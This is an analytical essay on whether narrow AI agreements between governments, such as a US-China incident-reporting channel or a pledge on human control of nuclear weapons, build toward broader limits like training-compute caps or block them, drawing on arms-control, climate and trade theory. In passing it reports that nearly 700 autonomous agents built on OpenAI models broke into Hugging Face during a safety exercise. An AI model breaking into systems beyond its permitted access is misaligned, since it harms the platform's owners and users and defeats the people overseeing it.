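# Do narrow AI agreements lead to broader limits or block them?

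## What a narrow AI agreement is, and how growth or blockage would show

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began with a 50 per cent cut in one family of chemicals and a freeze on another. By 2016 its parties had extended it to gases that do not harm ozone, according to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, an explainer from the US atmospheric agency NOAA. By contrast, CORSIA, a scheme under which airlines buy offsets for part of their carbon emissions, has been used to oppose a broader measure. In July 2026 ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency that runs the scheme, objected to a wider European carbon price on flights on the grounds that it would undermine CORSIA, the one global measure governments had already approved.

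Governments are now making partial agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). They find it easier to promise to warn each other when something goes wrong, or to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, than to restrain the most capable AI systems. These partial agreements could make broader limits more likely, or they could get in the way. People who want broader limits need to know which to expect before they spend years on small deals. Opponents of any limits need to know too, so they can judge which small deals are safe to accept.

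### The terms

A narrow agreement covers one use, risk, sector or procedure of a technology and does not limit the rest. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers one use of AI and does not limit how large a model either country trains or what a company may sell. Washington and Beijing also agreed to set up a channel in September 2026 for reporting dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. This agreement is narrow because it covers a procedure and forbids nothing.

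Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier keep changing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty, could still count the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as near the frontier. A general limit restricts the development or deployment of frontier AI regardless of its use.

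Agreements can grow in two directions. One is deepening, which means stricter rules on the same subject. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would need domestic laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for notifying the other country, and probably its own technical staff. The channel would have deepened if the two governments turned all of these into binding duties.

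A narrow agreement widens when it covers new subjects. The most likely AI example so far is uncertain. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems.

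New members count separately, since a third country could join the incident channel without making it stricter or broader. Scholars of European integration make much the same distinction between the subjects covered and strictness. In *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, Schmitter (2002) describes expansion in "scope and level of authority".

### What a general limit might consist of

The most technically detailed proposal is a cap on training. Developers build a frontier model by running specialised chips for weeks or months, and this work can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and want development halted, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. To prevent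 secret training, they would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. The cap is low enough that training DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly four times the permitted amount, would have exceeded it.

A fixed cap on computation becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 3.3 × 10²³ in a year at the slow end and about 1.7 × 10²² at the fast end. The lower figure is close to the threshold below which the draft treaty requires no approval. This is why Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research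 to the cap and let a technical body revise the thresholds.

A deployment licence applies later in a model's life. A company may train the model but may not release it until a public authority has tested and approved it. Treaty proposals tend to require approval earlier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four require an authority's approval before training starts and two would license developers or users. Barnett's account of the hardware explains the preference: training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run the finished model, and the files for a leading open model take up around one terabyte. A deployment licence therefore works only if nobody copies the model while the authority is deciding.

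Another kind of agreement is a pause, in which all parties stop the largest training runs for a time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the mechanism for this as a "Compute Pause Button". A pause could use the same threshold as a cap, and the hard part is deciding how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and ozone, and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify when development can safely resume. A state could withdraw sooner in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice.

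These forms overlap more than their names suggest. Barnett argues that the infrastructure needed to slow or steer AI development is largely the same as the infrastructure needed to halt it. If that is right, some narrow agreements would help much more than others in building a general limit. An agreement that required states to declare their large data centres would create infrastructure that a general limit could use, while the 2024 nuclear understanding creates none.

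### Four possible courses

In a ratchet, each agreement makes a stricter or broader one more likely and retreat harder. Scher and colleagues sketch an AI version, which they describe as hypothetical and not a recommendation. The United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, building on the nuclear understanding. They then set up secure channels between officials, make yearly confidential disclosures about high-consequence systems and give advance notice of large training runs. The two governments wait until after these steps to negotiate the ban on training above the threshold, with verification methods they have already tried out on each other.

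A ceiling, by contrast, is an agreement that makes stricter or broader rules less likely than they would have been without it. The US-China incident channel would be a ceiling if legislators who might have voted for a training cap decided that the channel had dealt with the danger.

An agreement stagnates if it stays in force, changes little and neither helps nor blocks other rules. An unamended text is poor evidence of stagnation. As Scher and colleagues note, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it but have adapted it through review conferences every five years. The Outer Space Treaty has also kept its original wording, while states have negotiated new treaties alongside it.

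Collapse means that parties withdraw or stop complying until little of the agreement remains. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 with no end date. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits.

Political scientists have an older list of this kind. The first theorists of European integration expected cooperation on coal and steel to "spill over" into other sectors more or less automatically. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, set out the alternatives that Schmitter later added:

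- build-up, where a body gains authority but no new subjects;
- spill-around, where governments create separate specialised bodies;
- muddle-about, where they carry on cooperating without changing the institutions;
- spill-back, where they withdraw from commitments;
- encapsulation, where the arrangement settles into stable self-maintenance.

Ratchet, stagnation and collapse all have rough counterparts here. A ceiling has none, and I suspect that is no accident of vocabulary.

 

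The listed terms describe what happens to an arrangement, but a ceiling concerns rules outside it that were never made, which are much harder to observe.

An agreement can also grow within its own subject while blocking broader limits. Over ten years, the incident channel might gain staff, faster notification and a lower threshold, while opponents of a training cap cite it as proof that no cap is necessary.

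### The counterfactual problem

Whether an agreement acted as a ratchet or a ceiling depends on what governments would have done without it, which nobody can observe or infer from the order of events.

When broader or stricter limits follow a narrow agreement, it can be hard to tell whether the agreement caused them. NOAA attributes the strengthening of the Montreal Protocol to two developments after 1987: the science became more certain, and substitutes for the chemicals became available. Both might have led to strict controls even if the first treaty had failed. Or the treaty may itself have hastened the search for substitutes, which is how a ratchet would work. NOAA compares projections for the original 1987 controls and several later, stricter ones with a modelled world without the protocol, in which emissions of all ozone-depleting substances grow by 3 per cent a year. These projections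 show how much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine each round of controls would keep out of the stratosphere, but not whether one round led governments to the next. To tell whether the 1987 agreement led to the stricter one of 1990, we would need to know what governments would have accepted in 1990 if they had signed nothing in 1987.

Selection makes it even harder to tell whether a narrow agreement led to a broader one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states often comply with treaties because they write ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance therefore doesn't show that enforcement hardly matters, as some scholars had concluded. Similarly, governments that sign a second, stricter agreement may be the ones that were heading there from the start.

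With AI, alarm over incidents could easily lead to both a narrow agreement and a broader limit. Before the September 2026 summit, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Suppose alarm over such episodes helped produce the incident channel, and a worse episode next year produces a cap on training. Historians would see a narrow agreement followed by a general limit, although the channel might have contributed nothing to the cap.

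The absence of broader rules is just as ambiguous. Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including the influence of AI companies, states' refusal of international verification and the spread of chips to places nobody can track. The list does not include an earlier narrow agreement. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. If he is right, the two countries would not agree to cap training in the next few years whether or not they had an incident channel, so the lack of a cap would not show that the channel had blocked one.

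A narrow agreement can lead to broader rules and still hold them back. Those rules may arrive later, or be weaker, than if governments had held out for more at the start.

### Signs to look for

Some observations still favour one course over another. The table sets the main signs beside other things that could produce them.

| Course | Signs | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Parties add subjects; budget and staff grow; a later agreement reuses the definitions, staff or reporting forms of the first | Rising alarm, firmer science, cheaper substitutes |
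| Ceiling | Opponents cite the agreement against further rules; a government shelves a stronger measure; campaigns dissolve after signature | Opposition that existed anyway; campaigns that ran out of money |
| Stagnation | Meetings repeat the same agenda; the budget stays flat; nobody mentions the agreement in debates on other rules | A slow start before later growth |
| Collapse | Missed meetings, unanswered notifications, accusations of breach, notice of withdrawal | Replacement by a stronger treaty, as when the World Trade Organization took over the rules of the 1947 trade agreement |

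Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A bigger budget shows that an organisation is prospering, but it could prosper while protecting a narrow remit from new bodies. Reuse is better evidence that a narrow agreement leads to broader limits. If negotiators of a training cap took over the incident channel's notification threshold and technical staff, we could identify what the first agreement had contributed, but not how the talks would have gone without it.

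Opponents of broader limits often cite an existing agreement, but this is easy to overrate as a sign of blockage. IATA, the airlines' trade association, argues that the wider European carbon price goes against the CORSIA agreement that Europeans helped to create. E&E News' *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* reported that the European Commission still proposed a wider price, though only for flights within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. The effect of IATA's argument therefore remains unclear. It is stronger evidence of blockage when a government gives up a stronger measure that it has ready. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* says that in 2012 the European Union confined its carbon price to flights within Europe and described the change as support for talks at ICAO. Campaigns that dissolve may matter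 as much as either of these signs, but they leave few records because the people who would have kept them have moved on.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain how an agreement might help or hinder later ones, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Theorists have also been badly wrong about how quickly broader agreements follow. In 1958 Ernst Haas, the founder of spillover theory, expected a European political community to form before the common market's twelve-year transitional period ended.

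Case histories give more direct evidence of causes. Minutes, letters and drafts can reveal whether a negotiator gave up a demand because of an earlier deal. But few cases are well documented, and people tend to pick the famous ones, which are famous because something dramatic happened. Statistical studies correct for this bias by including many agreements, even uneventful ones. They can establish how common growth is and which clauses go with it, but governments do not choose those clauses at random, so the Downs objection applies here too.

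Only experiments provide the missing comparison. A researcher can offer a weak measure to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and see whether the first group is less likely to support a strong measure. But the participants are usually members of the public or players in a game, and a foreign ministry under pressure from industry may behave differently.

Studying current AI policy means looking at the right subject and the right governments, but little time has passed. The US-China understanding on nuclear weapons was two years old in November 2026. At that age, the Montreal Protocol had only just entered into force, and its first amendment was still a year away.

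## Theory: why a narrow agreement might grow

A narrow agreement leads to a broader one only if it changes what governments believe about each other, how difficult the next step is, or who at home wants them to take it. Most of the theory about how this happens comes from work on arms control and climate policy. Much of the climate work concerns national laws, which a government can tighten without a rival's consent, so it applies only partly to treaties.

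The theory leads to quite different answers about whether a narrow agreement might grow for the US-China incident channel, the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and a hypothetical testing agreement. Under the testing agreement, two governments would let each other's specialists examine their most capable models before release.

### Trust learned from kept promises

Two governments may both want a limit on AI training and still not sign one, because neither knows whether the other would cheat. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models this problem with game theory, and Kydd extended the work in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Trustworthy states prefer to return cooperation and untrustworthy ones prefer to exploit it, but other states can't tell which kind they are dealing with. A state can show that it is trustworthy by taking a risk, and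 Kydd's central result is that this reassurance can work if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

A worked example shows what this requires. Each of two states gives the other a 0.5 chance of being trustworthy. A full deal, say a cap on training, gains a state 10 if the other honours it and loses it 20 if the other cheats. Trustworthy states always honour their deals, and untrustworthy ones always cheat on the full deal. If p is the chance that the other state is trustworthy, the full deal is worth

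10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

That is positive only when p is above 2/3. When p is 0.5, the deal is worth −5, so both states refuse it even if both are trustworthy.

Suppose the two states first try a deal at one-tenth of the stakes, which gains 1 or loses 2, and that an untrustworthy state would honour this trial 30 per cent of the time. The chance of a kept trial is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. By Bayes' rule, trust after a kept trial is 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77, which is enough to make the full deal worth about 3.08. The trial by itself loses slightly (0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05), but the 0.65 chance of going on to the full deal adds 2.00, so the whole sequence is worth about +1.95. A state that would refuse the full deal outright should therefore accept the trial.

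The result depends heavily on how an untrustworthy state behaves in the trial. If it honours the trial 90 per cent of the time, a kept trial raises trust only to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The full deal would still be worth about −4.2, so both states would still refuse it. The trial is now more attractive on its own, worth +0.85, because the other side nearly always complies, but it does not lead to the full deal. If untrustworthy states honour the trial more than 50 per cent of the time, one kept trial cannot raise trust to the 2/3 that the full deal requires at these stakes.

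Keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is therefore weak evidence that a state can be trusted, and repetition may not help much. If an untrustworthy state decided afresh each time, with a 90 per cent chance of complying, seven kept promises in a row would raise trust to about 0.68. But a state that complies because it sacrifices nothing by doing so will keep complying, so the seventh kept promise adds no evidence beyond the first.

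A smaller trial is safer to enter but also easier to honour, so an untrustworthy state has good reason to honour it if that gets the state into a large deal it can exploit. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe the resulting dispute. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other. Their opponents answer that well-meaning states can always find a signal that demands enough sacrifice to be credible without being too risky to send. The example supports the second view only when a state's initial trust is at least about 0.39. Below that, the state should refuse the trial as well, even at the favourable 30 per cent.

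For rivals who start with that little trust, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus suggest beginning with domestic policy in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*. A government can reveal its intentions through a choice at home, which its rival has less opportunity to exploit. After Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and loosened emigration rules, Western governments trusted Soviet intentions more. A law requiring a country's AI developers to report serious incidents would fit this idea fairly well. A unilateral cap on training would not, since the rival could use the time to take the lead.

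Real audiences may also learn less from good behaviour than Bayes' rule implies they should. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022), a survey experiment on the US public, found that people took aggressive acts by other states as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of other signals. If officials think the same way, one breach could undo the trust built by several kept promises.

The mechanism works only if an untrustworthy state would often break the promise and the other side could see whether it had. The nuclear understanding looks weak on both counts. A government with no wish to hand launch decisions to software gives up nothing by promising not to, and no outsider can inspect its command system. The incident channel is a better test, but only for incidents that a government would rather hide, such as an accident inside a military laboratory, and not for a break-in that newspapers have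 already covered. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, because it may mean that nothing happened or that somebody concealed it. The testing agreement comes closest to what Kydd's theory requires, but it is also the hardest of the three to get, because a government that opens an unreleased model to foreign specialists exposes something valuable.

### Costs already paid

An agreement can also make the next one cheaper. Suppose an inspectorate costs 100 to set up, and a second agreement that needs one would cost 20 to run and bring benefits of 60. Governments without an inspectorate would reject the second agreement because it would cost them 120 in total. Governments that already had one for another purpose would pay only the 20 and gain 40 overall.

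*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes something like this in the climate policies of California and Germany. California's Air Resources Board had regulated air quality for decades when the state turned to greenhouse gases, so it already had expert staff and a long, sometimes difficult relationship with the legislature. Germany founded its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, mainly to deal with nuclear safety. The ministry knew little about energy policy until 1991, when it became responsible for a law supporting renewable electricity. Its staff drew on that experience to design the renewable energy act of 2000.

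Staff and budget do not guarantee growth, though. Germany created an authority of about 160 people to run its part of the European carbon market, but Pahle and colleagues say it has mostly done administrative work and had less influence on later policy.

The staff, equipment and procedures paid for under one agreement help a second only if the second needs them too. An incident channel pays for secure lines, translators and officials on call. A training cap would use little of this, because it needs people who can count chips and inspect data centres. The testing agreement would pay for evaluators, secure rooms and procedures for handling confidential models. A deployment licence could use nearly all of these, but a training cap could use less, because it applies before there is a finished model to test. The nuclear understanding has no inspectorate that a later agreement could use.

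### Bodies that reduce uncertainty

Governments sometimes hold back because they do not know how serious a danger is or whether a limit is workable. A narrow agreement can set up a technical body to find out. From the mid-2000s, the German environment ministry commissioned long-term scenarios to show that renewable energy could supply a significant share of demand by mid-century. Pahle and colleagues think these studies arguably played an important part in Germany's 2011 decision to rebuild its energy system around renewables.

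The ministry was by then a leading advocate of that change, so its fact-finding was hardly neutral. It worked inside one country, but a rival government would be much less inclined to accept studies the other side had commissioned. This is an argument for a joint body whose methods both sides have approved in advance.

Better information makes a narrow agreement grow only if uncertainty was holding governments back and the findings support stricter rules. If joint tests showed that the models were less dangerous than people feared, support for a general limit would fall, and reasonably so. More measurement will also not change the position of a government that accepts that the danger is real but refuses to slow down because it fears losing a race.

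The testing agreement would produce the most useful evidence, because specialists from both countries would examine the same models. The incident channel could show which failures are common, but it would count only the failures members chose to report. A promise about nuclear command creates no new knowledge unless the parties also set up a body for it.

### Companies that gain from stricter rules

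When a rule's costs fall on a few well-organised industries and its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else, opponents organise more easily than supporters. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, therefore recommends that the first climate policies concentrate on building new interest groups and winning over existing ones. The German act of 2000 built new groups by directing money to manufacturers and investors outside the traditional power industry, whose large utilities were reluctant to change. Solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour that year. By 2017 renewable electricity cost almost as little as power from fossil fuels, partly because the protected market had given producers time to learn. In California, renewable energy companies and utilities helped oppose a 2010 ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed the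 state's greenhouse gas rules.

Conversion can go further when a restricted company sells the substitute, because a stricter rule then enlarges its market. DuPont, for example, came to sell substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

Investment by companies may also help countries trust each other. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, a study in the *British Journal of Political Science*, models firms that make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate. If competition is intense and the changes cost enough, a leader who intends to cooperate can show sincerity just by announcing that intention. This is probably because a leader who planned to break the deal would not want domestic firms to spend heavily on adjusting to it for nothing.

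This mechanism requires a product whose market grows as the rules tighten. A testing agreement would create work for companies that evaluate models, and they would gain from longer and more frequent tests. Some developers might also favour harder tests if they expected to pass and their rivals to fail. But a cap on training would remove what frontier developers sell, with no obvious replacement. Evaluation companies might not want a cap either, since they would have fewer new models to examine. The mechanism could well deepen a testing agreement without helping to bring about a general limit. Pahle and colleagues mention a similar problem in Germany, where anecdotal evidence suggests that renewable energy companies have opposed a stricter carbon price that would replace the support they receive. The incident channel and the nuclear understanding would create hardly any market.

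### Starting with the willing

A treaty that needs everyone's consent can require no more than its least willing member will accept. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom took up this problem in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), which concerns a group's admission standards and the order and speed with which it admits candidates. A narrow agreement might grow because the most willing states can write strict rules first and admit others later.

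Suppose five states would accept cuts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent in some harmful activity, and each has a veto over any treaty it helps write. A treaty written by all five requires a 10 per cent cut, while one written by the two keenest requires 40. The state that would have preferred 30 can then no longer bargain the figure down and must choose between joining at 40 and staying out. It may join if members reserve trade or technology for one another. Once inside, it cannot weaken the rule without the founders' agreement.

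The founders must be able to achieve something by themselves, and outsiders must not be able to undo it in the meantime. A training cap doesn't meet these conditions unless the United States and China are both founders. A treaty among countries that train no frontier models would restrain no frontier developers, and if only one of the two leaders joined, the other could pull ahead. The testing agreement is more suitable, because a few governments can improve their methods together without the rest. The incident channel would also gain from each new member that reported honestly, and other nuclear-armed states could join the 2024 understanding without harming its first two parties. But these agreements would probably grow by adding members, which can go on for years without bringing a general limit closer.

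### Small wins and the order of steps

Urpelainen (2013), in *A model of dynamic climate governance*, assumes that current politics rule out an immediate solution to global warming. He proposes that governments pursue "small wins" that build the technology and political support for more ambitious cooperation later, guided by a "big dream" of a comprehensive climate regime. On this view, two agreements with the same immediate benefit can differ greatly in value, depending on whom they strengthen.

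An incident channel would strengthen the officials who run it by giving them a budget to defend and perhaps a success to point to. A testing agreement would do more to strengthen specialists who want tighter control of frontier models. Neither would do much directly for people campaigning for a training cap. The guiding aim is also missing. Trump opposes international regulation of AI, so it is hard to read Washington's agreements with Beijing as deliberate steps towards a general limit.

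A narrow agreement could still grow without a plan. Pahle and colleagues describe sequences of policies but leave open whether policymakers intend them, and California's air pollution rules of the 1960s began to shape its utilities' interests long before the state had a climate policy. By contrast, Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) emphasises deliberate planning. It defines policy sequencing as governments choosing today's policy to remove the barriers to a stricter one later.

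Pahle and colleagues set out the idea at length in their 2017 report and then in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They call deepening "ratcheting up" and widening "ratcheting out", though the second term also covers new jurisdictions. They list four kinds of barrier: cost, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that others will free-ride. In their model, a policy can be only as strict as the most restrictive barrier allows. Suppose that, on a scale of ten, fear of free-riding permits AI limits of strength 2, industry opposition permits 4, and existing institutions permit 6. An agreement that improves the institutions from 6 to 9 leaves the limits at 2. One that eases the fear of free-riding from 2 to 7 lets the limits rise to 4, the most that industry opposition permits.

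Whether a narrow AI agreement leads to broader limits therefore depends heavily on the main obstacle to those limits. If it is fear that the other side would cheat, a testing agreement could help and an incident channel might help a little. If the US government would reject a training cap even if China were perfectly honest, the main obstacle is in Washington, and better relations with Beijing will not reduce it.

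Governments can also get past a barrier by granting exemptions. By 2016 Germany had at least partly exempted more than 2,100 companies from the surcharge that paid for renewables. Those companies used about a quarter of the country's electricity. Governments can later withdraw some concessions. German power stations, for example, at first received carbon permits free and later had to buy them at auction. That is mildly encouraging, because a narrow AI agreement resembles a broad one with very large exemptions. But a government can withdraw a concession to its own power stations by changing the law, whereas ending a treaty exemption requires the consent of the state that benefits from it.

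Some evidence suggests that such sequences are common. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards a carbon price. Order alone does not establish cause, so Pahle and colleagues also ask for evidence that a barrier existed, an account of how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and a stricter policy that followed as a consequence. They admit that this is very hard to establish.

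According to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, environmental agreements often deepen gradually, but studies of gradual growth generally treat enforcement as unimportant, and studies of enforcement tend to ignore gradual growth. This omission is serious for AI because members gain more by cheating on stricter limits. Parties to an incident channel that carries no penalties would also begin negotiating a training cap without ever having had to impose a penalty.

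## Theory: why a narrow agreement might block broader limits

An agreement that builds trust between governments can also give them less reason to adopt broader limits. It may satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded a strict rule, use up a concession that a negotiator could have traded for a strict rule, or create a group that profits from the existing arrangement. Companies sometimes plan this, but it can also happen unintentionally.

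### Companies that offer a little to avoid a lot

Forestalling means offering or accepting a weak rule to reduce the chance of a strong one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare an industry that does this to keep consumers out of politics with a firm that tries to keep a competitor out of its market. Campaigning is expensive for consumers, so companies can deter a campaign by restraining themselves first.

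Suppose a campaign would cost the public 30 and would certainly win a rule worth 100, leaving a net gain of 70. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 71, a campaign could add only 29, which is less than it costs. The public therefore doesn't campaign and the strong rule is never adopted, but the public has 71 instead of 70. If the campaign cost 60, measures worth 41 would be enough to prevent it. Companies can therefore offer less when the public finds it harder to organise, but the public never ends up worse off than if it had campaigned.

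Maxwell and colleagues also looked at releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases as the threat grew. This is evidence that threats produce restraint, but it does not show that the restraint kept a law from passing.

The public can lose if the strong rule is uncertain and a narrow deal makes it less likely, perhaps because legislators think the deal has solved the problem. Suppose the strong rule has a 0.5 chance of passing, would cost companies 100 and would give the public 100. With no deal, companies expect to lose 50 and the public expects to gain 50. A narrow deal would cost companies 20 and give the public 30, and the strong rule would replace it if it came. If q is the chance of the strong rule once the narrow deal exists, the expected cost to companies is

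100q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 80q,

which is below 50 when q is below 0.375. The public's expected benefit is

100q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 70q,

which is below 50 when q is below about 0.286.

Between those two values, both sides gain. If q is 0.33, for example, companies expect to pay 46.4 and the public expects to receive 53.1. The deal is a ceiling because it cuts the chance of the strong rule from 0.5 to 0.33, but the public is still better off with it.

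Industry support for a deal therefore doesn't prove that the public loses. It also doesn't prove that the deal acts as a ceiling, because companies may misjudge q or have other reasons to sign. For example, if the narrow deal also saved them 25 by replacing conflicting national rules, they would gain at any q below about 0.52, even if the deal left the chance of the strong rule unchanged at 0.5.

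A nearly empty deal is more dangerous to the public than the one in this example. If the narrow deal gave the public 2 instead of 30, the public would lose at any q below about 0.49, so even a slight fall in the chance of the strong rule would outweigh the deal's benefit.

Companies have many chances to forestall AI rules. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) finds that much of global AI policy centres on large companies voluntarily following government recommendations. Such schemes may also leave a later regulator with little to build on. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four scenarios for governing inference, the running of finished models, and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Three of its twenty mechanisms could not work under self-regulation because they need an independent body to vouch for the results. This is a judgement about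 feasibility, and a government could still create such a body later.

### Attention after a signing

Pressure for stricter rules can fall after an agreement is signed because campaigners find it harder to raise money and legislators move on to other problems. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, said on the Ecopolitics Podcast that governments under pressure can also deliberately point to an empty institution as proof that they have already acted, which makes their inaction look legitimate. Experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* give the idea some support, as modest company programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules.

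The US-China incident channel could lead to broader limits or block them. Published notifications would keep AI accidents in the news and might increase demand for limits. If the notifications were confidential, the two governments could handle accidents without the public hearing about them, and officials could still cite the channel as evidence that they had the problem under control.

### Settling the easy issue first

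Negotiators often combine issues so that each side gets something it wants. If they settle the easy issue separately, they may have nothing left to offer for the hard one.

Suppose a training cap is worth 6 to state A and −2 to state B. A testing agreement is worth 1 to A and 5 to B, whose specialists have more to learn. As a package, the two agreements are worth 7 to A and 3 to B, so both states sign. If they sign the testing agreement first, B already has its 5 and would lose 2 by accepting the cap.

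Withholding the testing agreement works only if B believes that A will go without its own gain of 1 until B accepts the cap. If B doubts this, A's refusal may leave both states with nothing. The argument also depends on the reluctant side valuing the easy issue. An incident channel benefits both governments in much the same way, so withholding it would give neither much leverage. Withholding the 2024 nuclear understanding would give even less.

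### Partial trade deals

Trade economists have studied a similar problem in detail. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, governments negotiated tariff cuts that applied to all members. Some also made regional deals that cut tariffs only for one another. When the GATT talks stalled in 1990 and regional deals were spreading, economists began to ask whether the regional deals were hindering a general agreement.

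Levy (1997), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, showed how a narrow trade agreement could lead voters to reject a broader one. Free trade gives people more choice of goods but can also lower some people's wages. Trade between two similar economies provides much of that choice with little of the harm to wages. *Big-Think Regionalism* (Baldwin 2008), a survey of the theory, calls this mechanism "cherry-picking".

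Suppose general free trade would give the decisive voter a gain of 10 from greater choice and a loss of 4 from lower wages, for a net gain of 6. A deal with one similar country gives the voter a gain of 8 and no loss. Once that deal exists, the voter would gain only 2 more from general free trade and still lose 4, so they reject a general deal they would have accepted at the start.

Levy also concludes that a bilateral deal can never increase political support for general free trade. Voters accept a bilateral deal only if it makes them better off, so they then compare general free trade with something better than what they had before. In *A political-economic analysis of free-trade agreements*, a comment on Levy's article, Liu identifies a problem with one of Levy's technical assumptions and reworks the model. Baldwin considers Levy's model highly stylised but thinks the blocking result holds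 more generally.

*Regionalism and Multilateralism* (Krishna, 1998) models how companies that gain from a regional trade deal can block general free trade. A regional deal may divert trade, meaning that buyers switch from outside suppliers to companies inside the bloc. Those companies then have reason to oppose general free trade, because it would let the outsiders compete on equal terms again. The more trade a regional deal diverts, the more likely it is to make general free trade politically impossible. In lecture slides on the same model, Krishna adds that diversion also makes a regional deal easier to pass, because both members gain at the expense of everyone else. The partial deals that governments find easiest to sign may therefore be the most likely to block a general one.

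Baldwin counters these models with a "juggernaut" argument. When tariff cuts are reciprocal, exporters lobby against their own country's tariffs to win lower tariffs abroad. As trade opens, exporting industries grow and protected ones shrink, so the next cut meets less resistance. A regional deal can start this process. It can also change what people know. In a model by Wei and Frankel that Baldwin describes, workers find out from a partial deal whether free trade would help or hurt them. Levy's "never" does not hold if the first deal changes who has political power or what people know about their own interests.

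Krishna's mechanism would apply only if a narrow AI agreement gave its members an advantage over outsiders. The incident channel gives them hardly any. A testing agreement might give them one if only companies that passed the tests could sell in both countries. Those companies might then oppose admitting competitors from elsewhere, which would do more to limit membership than to block a training cap.

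Cherry-picking is a more plausible danger. An incident channel lets governments claim credit for AI cooperation without imposing costs on developers. A later training cap would impose those costs and earn governments less credit than it would have without the channel. But the channel does little to make frontier AI safer, so a cap would still offer most of its safety benefit. A government that understood this would have about as much reason to want a cap as before, unless it mainly wanted the credit.

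### People who depend on the first scheme

The European Union gives some small developing countries preferential access to its market. Baldwin notes that some of them opposed agricultural liberalisation in the World Trade Organization's Doha Round. He thinks they would probably have pressed the EU to open its markets in sugar and other goods if they had not had the preferences. If so, the narrow concession turned likely supporters of the broader measure into opponents.

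The country that grants a preference may defend it too. Baldwin describes large countries using access to their markets as a "goodies bag", offering it in exchange for cooperation on matters such as drugs or terrorism. General tariff cuts would make that access less valuable. Statistical work he cites suggests that such preferences slowed general tariff cuts but did not stop them.

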